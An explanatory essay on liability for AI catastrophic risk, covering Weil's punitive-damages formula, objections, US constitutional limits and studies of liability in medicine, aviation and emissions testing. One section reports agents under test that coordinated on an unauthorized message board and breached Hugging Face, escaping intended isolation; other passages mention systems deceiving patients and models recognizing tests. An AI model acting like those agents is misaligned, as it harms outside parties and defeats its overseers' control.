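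Hanson wanted a policy that people who disagree about the danger could accept, because it costs little if near misses are rare. They would still have to agree on *M* and *F*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic about AI than Hanson, said he could see the scheme helping if every country enforced it. In 2024 Hanson added that most of the money should go to a much wider group than the victims. Weil's paper similarly suggests paying part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety. This would also reduce the windfall to a patient who lost $100,000 and would otherwise receive more than $20 million.

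A participant in an online discussion of *Foom Liability* objected that liability is for harms, not risks, and that nobody had described a harm short of extinction that someone could sue over. Weil's clinical trial example involves such a harm. The law also sometimes responds to harm that didn't happen. For example, Weil told AXRP that courts punish attempted murder more severely than assault.

Weil thinks Hanson's formula is arbitrary because it gives every condition the same weight and many of the conditions are matters of degree. A system might improve itself only slightly, but the jury would have to answer yes or no. The formula is also a metric-based rule, applied after the harm instead of before it. A developer could lower its possible damages by building a system for a narrower range of tasks, which may well be what Hanson wants. But it would gain nothing from precautions that don't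 affect the harm or the eight conditions.

Filan suggested looking for a simpler formula that gives roughly the same answers as Weil's. Weil liked the idea and said a legislature could require juries to use such a formula, but he didn't think anyone yet knew how to write one. Without legislation, an expert witness could at most recommend it to a jury.

### Preventing the warnings instead of the catastrophe

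Weil's formula is partly designed to deal with his own worry that companies might prevent warning cases without reducing the danger behind them.

Suppose a developer learns to prevent half the warning cases, so that the chance of one falls from 10 percent to 5 percent, but the danger of catastrophe stays the same. If *CT* means expected harm, it also halves, and the award in any remaining case doubles from $20 billion to $40 billion. The developer still expects to pay $2 billion in punitive damages and saves only half a million dollars in expected compensation. If *CT* means actual harm, the award stays at $2 billion and the expected payment falls from $200 million to $100 million, so the developer would profit from suppressing warnings.

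Even the better version of the formula has two gaps. Weil accepts that a developer that eliminates compensable harm will owe no punitive damages, whatever danger remains. A developer also gains from making a warning case less likely once the award exceeds what it can pay. If the chance of a warning case is 10 percent and the award is $20 billion, a developer worth $20 billion can pay in full. If the chance falls to 5 percent, the award doubles to $40 billion, but the developer can still pay only $20 billion. Its expected payment falls from $2 billion to $1 billion, although the risk of a catastrophe is the same.

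The elasticity term adjusts for how much preventing each kind of injury also reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a system is likely to cause $5 million of harm by giving wrong drug doses and $5 million by deceiving patients. A simple filter would stop the wrong doses but barely affect the catastrophic risk, so *EP* is 0.1. Only better training would stop the deception, and it would reduce the catastrophic risk in proportion, so *EP* is 1. Each group's share of the $2 billion is scaled by its *EP* relative to the average of 0.55, so about $1.82 billion goes to the deceived patients and $180 million to the others. Preventing the deception therefore saves the developer far more.

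If juries could measure *N* exactly, they would hardly need the elasticity term, since a solvent developer would expect to pay *N* however they divided it among cases. The term matters if juries can't tell how dangerous this particular system was and use a typical figure instead. The developer then can't lower *N* by being careful, but it can still try to avoid the cases with the largest awards. The elasticity term makes those the cases most closely connected to a catastrophe.

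It is hard to see how a jury would estimate the elasticities. It would have to decide which precautions the developer would have taken against the plaintiff's injury, and how much those precautions would also have reduced the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. The elasticity may be close to zero if the developer would have used a filter, and close to one if it would have retrained the model. Strict liability was supposed to spare the court a similar question about reasonable care. The jury would also need the average elasticity for every other kind of harm the system could do, including harms to people outside the case.

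Weil intends punitive damages for cases where preventing the injury would also tend to prevent a catastrophe, but the formula can award them in other cases. If every compensable harm has an elasticity of 0.1, then *EP*/*EA* is 1 and the victims still receive the whole $2 billion, though preventing their injuries would hardly affect the catastrophe. Before using the formula, a court would have to decide separately whether preventing the injury would also tend to prevent the catastrophe.

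### Trout's objections

In his 2024 paper on uninsurable risks, Trout objects that Weil's proposed use of punitive damages has no precedent, could violate the Constitution and would require a change that affects all of tort law. He also doubts that courts will find enough smaller harms that are correlated with catastrophes. Even if they do, he thinks punitive damages would send developers an "oblique and noisy signal" about what to fix. A developer that paid $2 billion over a drug trial might not know whether to work on deception, monitoring or its legal defense.

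Weil told AXRP that noise in jury awards doesn't matter much if juries are right on average, because developers respond to the award they expect. That holds only if the developer can pay any award. Suppose the right award is $10 billion, and a jury is equally likely to award $1 billion or $19 billion, which is right on average. A developer worth $12 billion would lose $1 billion in one case and $12 billion in the other, for an average of $6.5 billion instead of $10 billion.

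Weil also replies that regulators need the same estimate of the danger, need it earlier, and must work out what developers should do about it, which a jury needn't do. This is true of a regulator that wants to set the best possible level of safety, but many useful rules don't need a precise estimate. A precaution that costs $50 million and halves the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is worth $100 million if that chance is 0.02 percent and $10 billion if it is 2 percent, so a regulator can justify requiring it anywhere in that range. The punitive damages Weil proposes would vary a hundredfold over the same range. His reply is stronger for expensive precautions, such as a long delay before release, where a regulator who misjudged the danger could do a lot of damage.

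Trout thinks his own plan, in which developers would pay fees to the government as insurer of last resort, would mean less litigation and a clearer signal to developers, provided the fees reflected each developer's risk. In his paper on nuclear power, he also proposes making developers strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. He would limit that liability and require insurance for it. Like Weil, he would treat near misses specially, but developers would pay only for harm that happened.

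Weil opposes limiting AI developers' liability the way Congress limited liability for nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act. He thinks such a limit makes sense if the purpose is to make sure victims get paid, and he accepts that regulators know how to make a reactor safe. Nobody knows how to make AI safe, so he wants developers to bear the risk of the largest losses themselves.

The disagreement over punitive damages is partly about how closely small and large disasters are connected. Trout wrote in 2025 that where large catastrophes and existential risks go together, reducing the risk of large catastrophes should also reduce existential risk. He used this to support insurance against catastrophes of a few billion dollars. These are much closer in scale to the end of civilization than a drug's side effects in 100 people are, so a precaution against them is more likely to help prevent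 the end of civilization too.

### What American law allows

The first legal obstacle is that punitive damages require malice or recklessness. Weil described recklessness on the AXRP podcast as conduct so bad that even an ordinary careless person wouldn't do it. Calandrillo would drop the requirement wherever a wrongdoer might escape liability, and Polinsky and Shavell's rule also omits it. Courts haven't followed this advice, and Weil doesn't expect them to adopt his own proposal.

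State legislatures could remove the requirement by statute before anyone was hurt, whereas a court has to wait for a case. But Weil concedes that when legislatures change tort law, they nearly always make it harder to sue. He thinks his proposal has a better chance if a frightened public starts to demand bans on AI development, since making companies pay for the risks they create would then look moderate. He was still presenting the whole package in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) announced a talk on strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

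A statute would still have to satisfy the US Constitution. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), Alabama's courts awarded a man $4,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages because BMW had sold him a repainted car as new. The US Supreme Court found the punitive award so excessive that it violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of the punitive award to the harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct.

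In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a Utah couple won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages from their car insurer, which had refused to settle a claim against them. The Supreme Court rejected the punitive award and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The Utah court had defended the amount partly by saying the company would face punishment in only one case in 50,000. The Supreme Court replied that this argument, a version of the multiplier principle, had little to do with the harm to the couple. The Court has said, however, that higher ratios may be justified where an injury is hard to detect.

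*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is probably the biggest obstacle. A smoker's widow won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages from a cigarette company. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the lawsuit, though it may consider the danger to others when deciding how reprehensible the conduct was. The Court has also let juries consider harm that might have happened, and in 1993 it upheld a punitive award of more than 500 times the actual loss partly for that reason. But in *Philip Morris* it said this meant potential harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of the $1 trillion loss in Weil's example would fall on people other than the 100 patients.

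If the highest permissible ratio were nine to one, the patients could receive $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5 percent of what Weil's formula requires. With a 10 percent chance of a warning case, the developer would expect to pay $9 million for a catastrophic risk of $2 billion.

Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, concludes that the Supreme Court has "all but rejected" deterrence as a reason for punitive damages in favor of punishment. She notes that punitive damages are a matter of state law, so states keep some freedom to adopt deterrence as their goal. Weil hopes a statute would help by warning companies in advance what they might owe, since lack of notice is one of the Court's concerns. That seems right, but notice alone wouldn't answer the objection about harm to strangers. A legislature might do better to make the payment a civil penalty that the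 state collects, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

### The breach of Hugging Face

An attack in July 2026 came close to Weil's idea of a warning case. On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it between July 11 and 13, according to its later *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

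Weil's formula starts from a plaintiff's losses, but the eight states that cite the attack in their suits against OpenAI aren't suing to recover Hugging Face's losses. Hugging Face might prefer not to sue, because Nvidia agreed to buy it in September, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026), and OpenAI is one of Nvidia's most important customers.

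If it did sue, it might claim that OpenAI had interfered with its property, though courts normally require the interference to be intentional. Weil's bills in Rhode Island and New York would fit better, because they cover unintended acts.

The cost to Hugging Face is unclear, but suppose it proved losses of $5 million for investigating and repairing the damage. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of something far worse. Hugging Face's expert could say that hundreds of agents had secretly worked together against an outside target and might have attacked hospitals or escaped from OpenAI's control altogether. If the jury accepted a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, *N* would be $1 billion. OpenAI's expert could cite METR's finding that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. If that persuaded the jury that the chance was one in a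 million, *N* would be $1 million.

Both experts would have to say what OpenAI should have believed before it started the test. The evidence about the agents' motives came later, so the most useful evidence would be OpenAI's records of how its agents had behaved in earlier tests and how well it had isolated them.

The jury would also have to decide how likely a compensable breach had been. If OpenAI should have expected one in 100 such tests to cause $5 million of harm, the expected harm was $50,000, so the formula multiplies *N* by 100. The award would be $100 million if the jury believed OpenAI's expert, and $100 billion if it believed Hugging Face's.

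To estimate the elasticity, the jury would have to choose the relevant precaution. Better isolation would probably have prevented the breach and would also protect against catastrophes during other tests, but it would do little about a model that behaved badly after release. Training the agents not to attack outsiders might help both during tests and after release, but it is harder to do and harder for a jury to evaluate.

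OpenAI became more cautious after the breach without any award of punitive damages. For two weeks it paused training aimed at deploying its latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Weil's scheme would have given it a financial reason to do more before the test. To win punitive damages under existing law, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI had been malicious or reckless. Even then, with losses of $5 million, an award above about $45 million would be open to constitutional challenge, however dangerous the jury thought the test had been.

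## What liability has done to safety in other industries

Courts have decided too few cases against AI developers to show whether liability changes how they work. Doctors, hospitals and aircraft makers have faced lawsuits for decades, and American legislatures have changed the rules often enough for economists to compare behavior before and after. If liability encourages people to prevent harm of every kind, those who face less of it should become less careful about everything that can hurt others, including things no court would check. If it encourages only the precautions a court can see, people who face less of it should mostly drop those that would help them at trial. The studies of oil drillers and chemical plants can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they tested only whether companies that avoid paying for harm cause more of it.

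The most evidence comes from medicine. Patients who sue a doctor normally have to prove negligence, so the medical studies can't show what effect Weil's strict liability would have.

### Patients who cannot sue

An American soldier who gets bad care from a military doctor at a base hospital cannot sue the doctor or the government. His wife can sue over bad care at the same hospital, and he can sue over bad care at a civilian hospital under contract. Frakes and Gruber (*Defensive Medicine*, 2019) used these differences to measure how the threat of a lawsuit affects medical care.

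The study used the records of nearly 12 million people covered by the military health system between 2003 and 2013, focusing on hospital stays. Base hospitals may differ from civilian ones in many ways, so the study compared the care of soldiers on and off base with that of family members and retirees, who can sue in either place. For example, if soldiers' care cost 8 percent less on base than off, and families' care cost 3 percent less, the remaining 5 percentage points would be the effect of the soldiers' inability to sue. A second test used the closure of some base hospitals, which moved soldiers to places where they could sue.

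Frakes and Gruber used two methods, and both showed that soldiers who couldn't sue got about 5 percent less care. Most of the difference was in diagnosis, where these soldiers got 22 percent fewer tests, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that these soldiers were more likely to die or to return to the hospital. They call the evidence on spending "suggestive". According to the summary, military doctors are also more often on salary, and soldiers are healthier than most patients.

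Another reason for caution is that the hospitals that treated soldiers also treated wives, children and retirees who could sue. If doctors form careful habits because some patients can sue, they probably keep those habits with soldiers too, and a comparison between patients in the same hospital would miss that benefit. An AI developer is in a similar position, because it usually offers one model to everybody. The study shows what happens when a few patients lose the right to sue, which may be quite different from what would happen if nobody could sue.

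### Defensive medicine

Defensive medicine is care that protects a doctor from lawsuits without improving the patient's health. *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation* distinguishes ordering extra tests and procedures from refusing to perform risky ones.

Extra testing can be a form of multitask distortion. Suppose a doctor has 20 minutes with a man who has back pain, and can either question and examine him or order a scan. The scan leaves an image that an expert witness can show to a jury, while the conversation leaves only a few typed lines. If the man turns out to have a tumor, his lawyer will ask why she didn't order the scan. If courts judge her by her records, she therefore has more reason to order scans than to talk with patients, just as the developer in the two-task example cut security because the court could judge only testing.

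In a survey of American neurosurgeons, *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, 72 percent said they had ordered scans solely to protect themselves, and 67 percent said they had ordered laboratory tests for the same reason. The article suggests that such scans are becoming a normal part of a first examination. Courts judge a doctor partly by what other doctors do, so as defensive scans become more common, skipping one could become riskier.

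Surveys are weak evidence, since doctors pay for malpractice insurance and have an interest in blaming lawsuits for waste. Spending figures are somewhat better. A clinical review, also called *Defensive Medicine*, describes a study in which doctors whose patients' hospital care cost an average of $39,379 faced a 0.3 percent annual risk of a claim, compared with 1.5 percent for doctors whose patients' care cost $19,725. Higher spending does seem to reduce claims, but the study can't show whether the extra care helped doctors defend themselves in court or harmed fewer patients. The review also cites an estimate that defensive medicine made up 2.8 percent of American health spending in 2008, or about $55 billion.

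So the best-supported harm from defensive medicine is waste. Multitask distortion predicts a worse one, that patients suffer because the doctor neglects other work. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence for that either way, since they measured deaths, readmissions and spending, which would not reveal shorter conversations with patients. An AI developer that followed Chan's "defensive design", adding warnings and logs without improving the model, would be acting like the doctor who orders the scan, but it might give up something more valuable than the doctor does.

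### Births and damage caps

Many states have limited what injured people can collect, most commonly by capping noneconomic damages, which compensate for pain and suffering. In the working paper *First Do No Harm* (2006, revised 2008), Currie and MacLeod studied how such laws affected births in the United States between 1989 and 2001.

Currie and MacLeod found that caps on malpractice damages raised the rate of caesarean sections by about 5 percent and the rate of preventable complications by about 6 percent. If fear of lawsuits were what made doctors operate, caps should have reduced caesareans. Currie and MacLeod's explanation is that doctors earn about twice as much for a caesarean as for a normal delivery, but the operation has risks of its own, so fear of a lawsuit had been discouraging them from operating in borderline cases.

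Under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, a patient hurt by two defendants could collect all the damages from the richer one, even if it caused only a small part of the harm. Some states changed the rule so that a defendant could owe the full amount only if it was at least 50 percent responsible. Currie and MacLeod argue that this tied what each defendant expected to pay more closely to its own care. The change reduced caesareans by about 7 percent and preventable complications by 13 percent.

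Several checks support these results. The laws had no effect on complications that a doctor can't prevent, such as a baby in the breech position. Most of the laws applied to all injury suits, so legislators probably weren't reacting to trends in childbirth. State courts also struck some of them down, which let Currie and MacLeod see what happened when a limit disappeared. But the result for caps is less secure than the other result, because it changes when they study caps separately from the other reforms.

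Neither reform affected low APGAR scores, which are quick ratings of a newborn's condition, so the harm and the benefit fell mainly on mothers. Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry*, also found no link between bad birth outcomes and tort reforms or insurance premiums, and concluded that fear of lawsuits may lead obstetricians to take more precautions than are worthwhile. Currie and MacLeod would not expect to learn much from premiums, because insurers set them for a whole specialty in an area, so a doctor can't lower hers by being careful, and because claims take an average of six years to settle.

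The joint-liability result is more useful for AI, because a developer, a company that adapts its model and a user may all contribute to a harm. If victims can always collect everything from the richest company, the others have less reason to be careful. But this traditional rule also protects victims when the company most at fault can't pay, which may be true of Character.AI. A jury can usually work out what a doctor and a nurse each did in a delivery room, but it would find it much harder to divide responsibility between a model's training and another company's changes to it. A reform that made hospitals safer might therefore have little effect on AI companies.

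### Injuries that rarely lead to lawsuits

The best evidence that liability encourages overall safety comes from hospitals in Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, five states that capped noneconomic damages between 2003 and 2005. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) found that preventable hospital injuries became more common where states had adopted caps.

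An earlier draft compared the five states with 26 that adopted no cap in those years and found that a broad range of avoidable injuries rose by 10 to 15 percent. The rise was gradual, which is consistent with hospitals slowly ceasing to enforce their own standards. Deaths didn't rise noticeably. Black told Relias Media, a news publisher for hospital managers, "Hospitals make more mistakes, but they're not bad enough to kill you."

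The draft's most interesting finding is that surgeons left more objects inside patients, which is an easy mistake to sue over, and patients also got more bloodstream infections from tubes in their large veins, which rarely lead to suits. According to *New Studies Show* (2014), from the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns against damage caps, the draft called this "general deterrence", meaning that the threat of lawsuits makes people careful in general. In the terms of the two-task example, more care on one task would increase care on the other instead of reducing it. A hospital that trains its staff to count surgical sponges may also get better at keeping tubes clean.

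There are reasons to doubt this result. If it holds, and AI companies work the same way, a lawsuit over a chatbot might also make a developer more careful about theft, even though victims of theft can rarely sue. That would be a strong argument for liability.

Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor who reviewed the draft for Jotwell in 2015, found it surprising that caps would matter so much. Only about 2 percent of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims earns nothing. So roughly one in 60 of these patients receives any money, and insurers usually pay it. In the two-task example, a recovery rate of one in 60 would raise the developer's share of the harm from 50 percent to about 51 percent, which would hardly change the developer's behavior. Caps remove only part of this small incentive. In *Medical Malpractice Reform*, Seabury, Helland and Jena (2014) studied 220,653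 claims and found that caps reduced the average payment by 15 percent.

So if doctors and hospitals responded only to money, injuries shouldn't have risen by anything like 10 percent. They may also respond to other things, such as the shame of a lawsuit or the harm to a doctor's reputation. Every malpractice payment made for a doctor goes into a national data bank that hospitals can search. Or something besides the caps may have made hospitals less safe, a possibility Zabinski and Black conceded in their draft. Their measure of injuries also comes from hospital bills, which miss many injuries.

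Other researchers mostly disagree with Zabinski and Black. A literature review by Courtemanche and co-authors concludes that most evidence shows damage caps reducing health spending without hurting patients. The findings may conflict partly because many earlier studies looked at deaths, or looked only at the years just after a cap took effect. Both kinds of study would miss a slow rise in less serious injuries. Zabinski and Black's published article also describes the result more cautiously than their draft did. A summary of the article from Zabinski's consulting firm describes it as an increase in "certain non-fatal adverse patient safety events".

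The two sides also disagree about costs. The Center for Justice & Democracy cites work by Black and others, which found that caps did not change what Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, spent on hospitals but raised what it spent on doctors by 4 to 5 percent. This fits the result for caesareans better than it fits the military study. Fear of lawsuits may lead doctors to order more tests but perform fewer risky procedures. If so, the measured effect on total spending would depend on which kind of care a study covers.

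### Small airplanes

Small airplanes are a good test of Shavell's prediction that people who expect compensation take less care, because pilots have a lot of control over whether they crash.

Before 1994, American manufacturers could be sued over any plane they had ever built, including planes from the 1930s that people still flew. That year, Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for small planes more than 18 years old. Lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from a high of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

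*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) compared planes that had passed the law's 18-year age limit with planes that hadn't. The chance of an accident fell by about 11 percent when a plane's owner lost the right to sue the manufacturer. A manufacturer can't redesign a plane that is already 18 years old, so the drop must have come from somebody else's behavior. A test using only planes that turned 18 after the law passed gave nearly the same figure. When the analysis was repeated as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared.

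Owners seem to have flown less and taken more care. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5 percent, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by 67 percent from a low level. Pilots also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. Helland and Tabarrok estimate that the law prevented about 150 accidents and 58 deaths a year, compared with 689 deaths in 1993. The later, published version of their paper raised the estimated fall in accidents to 13.6 percent, according to Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013).

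People became more careful even with their own lives when their families lost the chance of compensation, so users of AI systems might respond at least as strongly when they stand to lose only money. A company that expects a developer to pay for an AI agent's mistakes has less reason to check the agent's work. The study can't show how developers would respond, however, because it was deliberately limited to a situation in which manufacturers couldn't change anything. Its findings also don't apply to strangers, who can do little to avoid harm from a system they never used.

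Liability can also leave people using older and more dangerous products. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, cutting sales of new small planes by 90 percent. Owners kept flying old ones, and the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Some people built their own planes, which crash more often. A deep recession in the early 1980s must have hurt sales too, so liability may explain less of the decline than Nelson and Drews claim.

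The same mechanism could apply to AI, though nobody has tested it there. If liability made the major developers' systems expensive or very restrictive, some customers would turn to open-weight models that nobody maintains. Strict liability might then make each new system safer but leave more people using unsafe ones.

### New inventions

Strict liability should reward a company for finding precautions nobody has thought of, but the cost of lawsuits can also discourage inventions in general. Studies by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo provide evidence of both effects.

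*Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) compared medical device patents in states that limited doctors' and hospitals' liability with those in other states. After the limits took effect, inventors filed about 14 percent fewer patents. The fall was largest in the medical fields where patients sue most often. This suggests that doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for devices that make mistakes less likely, and that companies invent more of them as a result. The limits had little effect on the most valuable patents, so the lost inventions may not have mattered much.

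Their later study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), is about companies that supply raw materials. In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by Vitek began to fail, and the company went bankrupt. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of these cases but spent heavily defending them, and it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patents for implants fell by about a third compared with other medical devices. In 1998, Congress passed a law protecting suppliers of implant materials from most such suits.

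The suppliers earned very little from implants, so even a small risk of lawsuits was enough to drive them out. Ramakrishnan fears this effect when an AI developer earns the same subscription fee whether or not its model answers a risky request. A developer whose main business was at stake would be less likely to leave. Patent counts include inventions of all kinds, so neither study shows whether liability made devices safer.

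Liability may be especially hard on new products because courts are more suspicious of unfamiliar dangers. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that this bias would discourage a new product even if it were safer than the one it replaced. An AI driving system that crashed half as often as human drivers but in unfamiliar ways could face this problem.

### Judging a precaution after the harm

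A jury considers a precaution only after somebody has been hurt, which affects what it judges to have been reasonable. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the size of this effect in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked people about a city that owned a drawbridge and could have paid an operator to watch it through the winter to prevent a flood. One group decided in advance whether the city should hire the operator. Another group learned that a flood had happened and decided whether the city had been negligent in not hiring one.

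About a quarter of the first group thought the city should pay for the operator. In the second group, 57 percent found the city negligent for not paying, which was the choice most of the first group had recommended. The second group also judged a flood to have been more likely than the first group did. Kamin and Rachlinski told a third group to guard against the influence of hindsight, but the instruction made no significant difference.

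These people read a summary and decided alone, whereas a real jury hears days of evidence and discusses it. Professionals show a similar bias, however. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anesthesiologists to judge descriptions of care that differed only in the result. The share who thought the care was appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm to the patient was permanent than when it was temporary.

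Hindsight matters least under strict liability, because the jury only has to measure a loss. Under negligence, hindsight can lead a jury to make a developer pay even for a sensible decision.

This isn't always bad for safety. Suppose that, in the two-task example, juries hold the developer liable in 57 percent of cases however careful it has been. The developer then bears 78.5 percent of the harm, counting the half it already bears. It does about 3.1 units of testing and 6.3 of security, for a total of $146.6 million, well below the $156.5 million that results when an accurate court can judge only testing. Juries that ignore the precautions are unintentionally applying a weaker version of strict liability. But if hindsight instead leads juries to demand more of the precautions they can see, the developer does less security work, as it did under the standard of 10 units of testing.

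Weil's proposed punitive damages are the most exposed to hindsight bias, because juries would have to estimate a probability to set them. In his clinical trial example, a jury that had heard how the system deceived its patients might put the chance of catastrophe at 0.6 percent instead of 0.2 percent, which would triple the award to $6 billion. If the developer expected juries to triple every such risk, it would pay up to $3 billion for a precaution that saved society $1 billion. Weil would have juries set hindsight aside, but the drawbridge experiment suggests that telling them to won't be enough.

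### Hospital report cards

Metric-based rules also have a track record. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, so that surgeons wouldn't look bad for taking difficult cases.

*Is More Information Better?* (David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared older heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with similar patients elsewhere. After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, by a few percent when measured by their earlier hospital costs. Surgeons could see signs of illness that the states' adjustment for patients' health missed, so they could improve their scores by avoiding the sickest patients. They also operated on more fairly healthy people.

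The report cards made sick patients more likely to go to the hospitals best able to treat them. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that, at least in the short run, the report cards raised costs and left patients worse off overall, especially the sickest ones. Hospitals might have improved their surgery over a longer period than the study covered.

The states had measured deaths, which is close to what patients care about, but the measure failed because it counted only people who had the operation. If a surgeon turned away a very sick man who then died of a heart attack, the death didn't appear in anyone's score. Liability has a similar gap, because a patient whom no surgeon will accept usually has nobody to sue. An AI developer could respond to either regime by refusing difficult users, such as people who mention suicide, and neither a score nor a lawsuit would reflect what happened to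 them afterward.

### Diesel emissions tests

Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests is a well-known case of a company cheating on a safety test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in nearly half a million cars could detect an emissions test from information such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves in a laboratory. The cars cleaned their exhaust properly during a test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

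Fully cleaning the exhaust had drawbacks for Volkswagen, including more wear on the filter that catches soot. The software let its cars pass the emissions test and avoid those drawbacks on the road, so the test rewarded clean exhaust only for the few minutes it lasted.

The distortion extended beyond one company and beyond illegal software. In 2014, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, reported that 15 modern diesel cars driven on the road emitted on average about seven times the European limit. European rules let manufacturers reduce exhaust cleaning when necessary to protect the engine, and the official test covered a narrow range of driving conditions.

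Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the gap by attaching portable equipment to Volkswagen cars and driving them around. A regulator can therefore catch this kind of cheating quite cheaply by testing products in ordinary use at times the company can't predict. This may be harder with AI, since a model could learn to recognize a test without anyone programming it to.

Liability then punished Volkswagen heavily, but it didn't compensate the people who had breathed the fumes. A 2016 settlement in the United States was worth up to $14.7 billion, of which about $10 billion was for owners and lessees of the cars. Another $2.7 billion went to projects that reduce pollution. This was a substitute for paying damages to victims, since someone with asthma, for example, couldn't realistically prove that a Volkswagen had caused an attack.

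| Regime | What it distorted | Size of the effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice suits against military doctors (Frakes and Gruber) | Doctors ordered more tests for patients who could sue | 22% fewer tests and 5% less care without the right to sue, with no measured harm | Good, but misses habits that protect all patients |
| Damage caps and births (Currie and MacLeod) | With less to fear, doctors performed more caesareans | Caesareans up 5%, preventable complications up 6% | Moderate, since the effect of caps is hard to separate from that of other reforms |
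| Damage caps and hospital safety (Zabinski and Black) | Care declined even where suits were rare | Avoidable injuries up 10–15% in the draft | Disputed |
| Product liability for old planes (Helland and Tabarrok) | Pilots took less care when they could sue | Accidents down about 11% after the right to sue ended | Good for customers, silent on manufacturers |
| Product liability for new planes (Nelson and Drews) | Owners kept older, less safe planes | Accident rate up 25–35% | Moderate, since sales also fell for other reasons |
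| Suits against suppliers of implant materials (Galasso and Luo) | Suppliers left, and inventors filed fewer patents | Implant patents down about a third | Good for one episode, but doesn't measure safety |
| Report cards for heart surgery (Dranove and colleagues) | Surgeons avoided the sickest patients | Surgery patients healthier by a few percent, with worse results for sick patients overall | Good for the short run |
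| Diesel emissions tests (Volkswagen) | Cars cleaned their exhaust fully only during tests | Up to 40 times the legal limit on the road | Very strong, since the company admitted it |

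## How to combine liability with measured rules

Most of the industries in these studies faced both liability and measured rules. New York published surgeons' death rates, and patients could also sue. Volkswagen had to pass an emissions test, and it paid a settlement when its cheating came to light. Yet economists long treated the two instruments mainly as alternatives and recommended whichever cost less to run. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, noted that the two were often used together in practice. An American drug company, for example, has to test a new medicine before the government lets it sell the drug, and patients can still sue the company afterward.

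### A minimum standard under liability

Shavell's finding that a regulator should set a lower minimum when firms also face liability is easier to see in his numerical example. Each firm's accidents would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the regulator can't tell the firms apart. If it relies on a safety standard alone, it should make each firm spend $86.12 on care. (The figure is small because a little care prevents nearly all accidents in the example.)

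Suppose each firm has $80,000 in assets and victims sue in 90 percent of cases. Most firms then spend more than $70 for fear of lawsuits, so the best standard falls to $70. That standard affects only firms whose accidents would do less than about $13,000 of harm, and they no longer have to spend as much as an average firm should. If firms have $70,000 and victims sue in 65 percent of cases, liability is weaker and the best standard is $76. If firms have $60,000 and victims sue in 50 percent of cases, liability adds nothing, and the best standard is again $86.12.

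The standard should also reflect anything the regulator knows that the firms don't. In a second version of the example, firms expect a hidden danger to add $10,000 to the harm. If the regulator knows the true figure is $20,000, it should raise the standard from $70 to $81. If it knows the hidden danger adds nothing, it should set no standard, because the firms are already too cautious.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen give a different reason for using both, which applies to negligence. A firm can't know exactly how much care a court will later demand. Extra care makes both an accident and a finding of negligence less likely. If the firm has a good idea of what the court will demand, a little extra care greatly improves its chances in court, so it takes more care than is worthwhile. If it has almost no idea, extra care hardly changes those chances, and the firm may escape liability anyway, so it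 takes too little care.

In this model, a legal minimum always makes the firm more careful, because the firm knows that no court will accept less. This helps only if the firm would otherwise have taken too little care. The best minimum is below the ideal level of care, since the firm will go beyond it. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology where courts might struggle to decide how much care to expect. Frontier AI is probably similar today.

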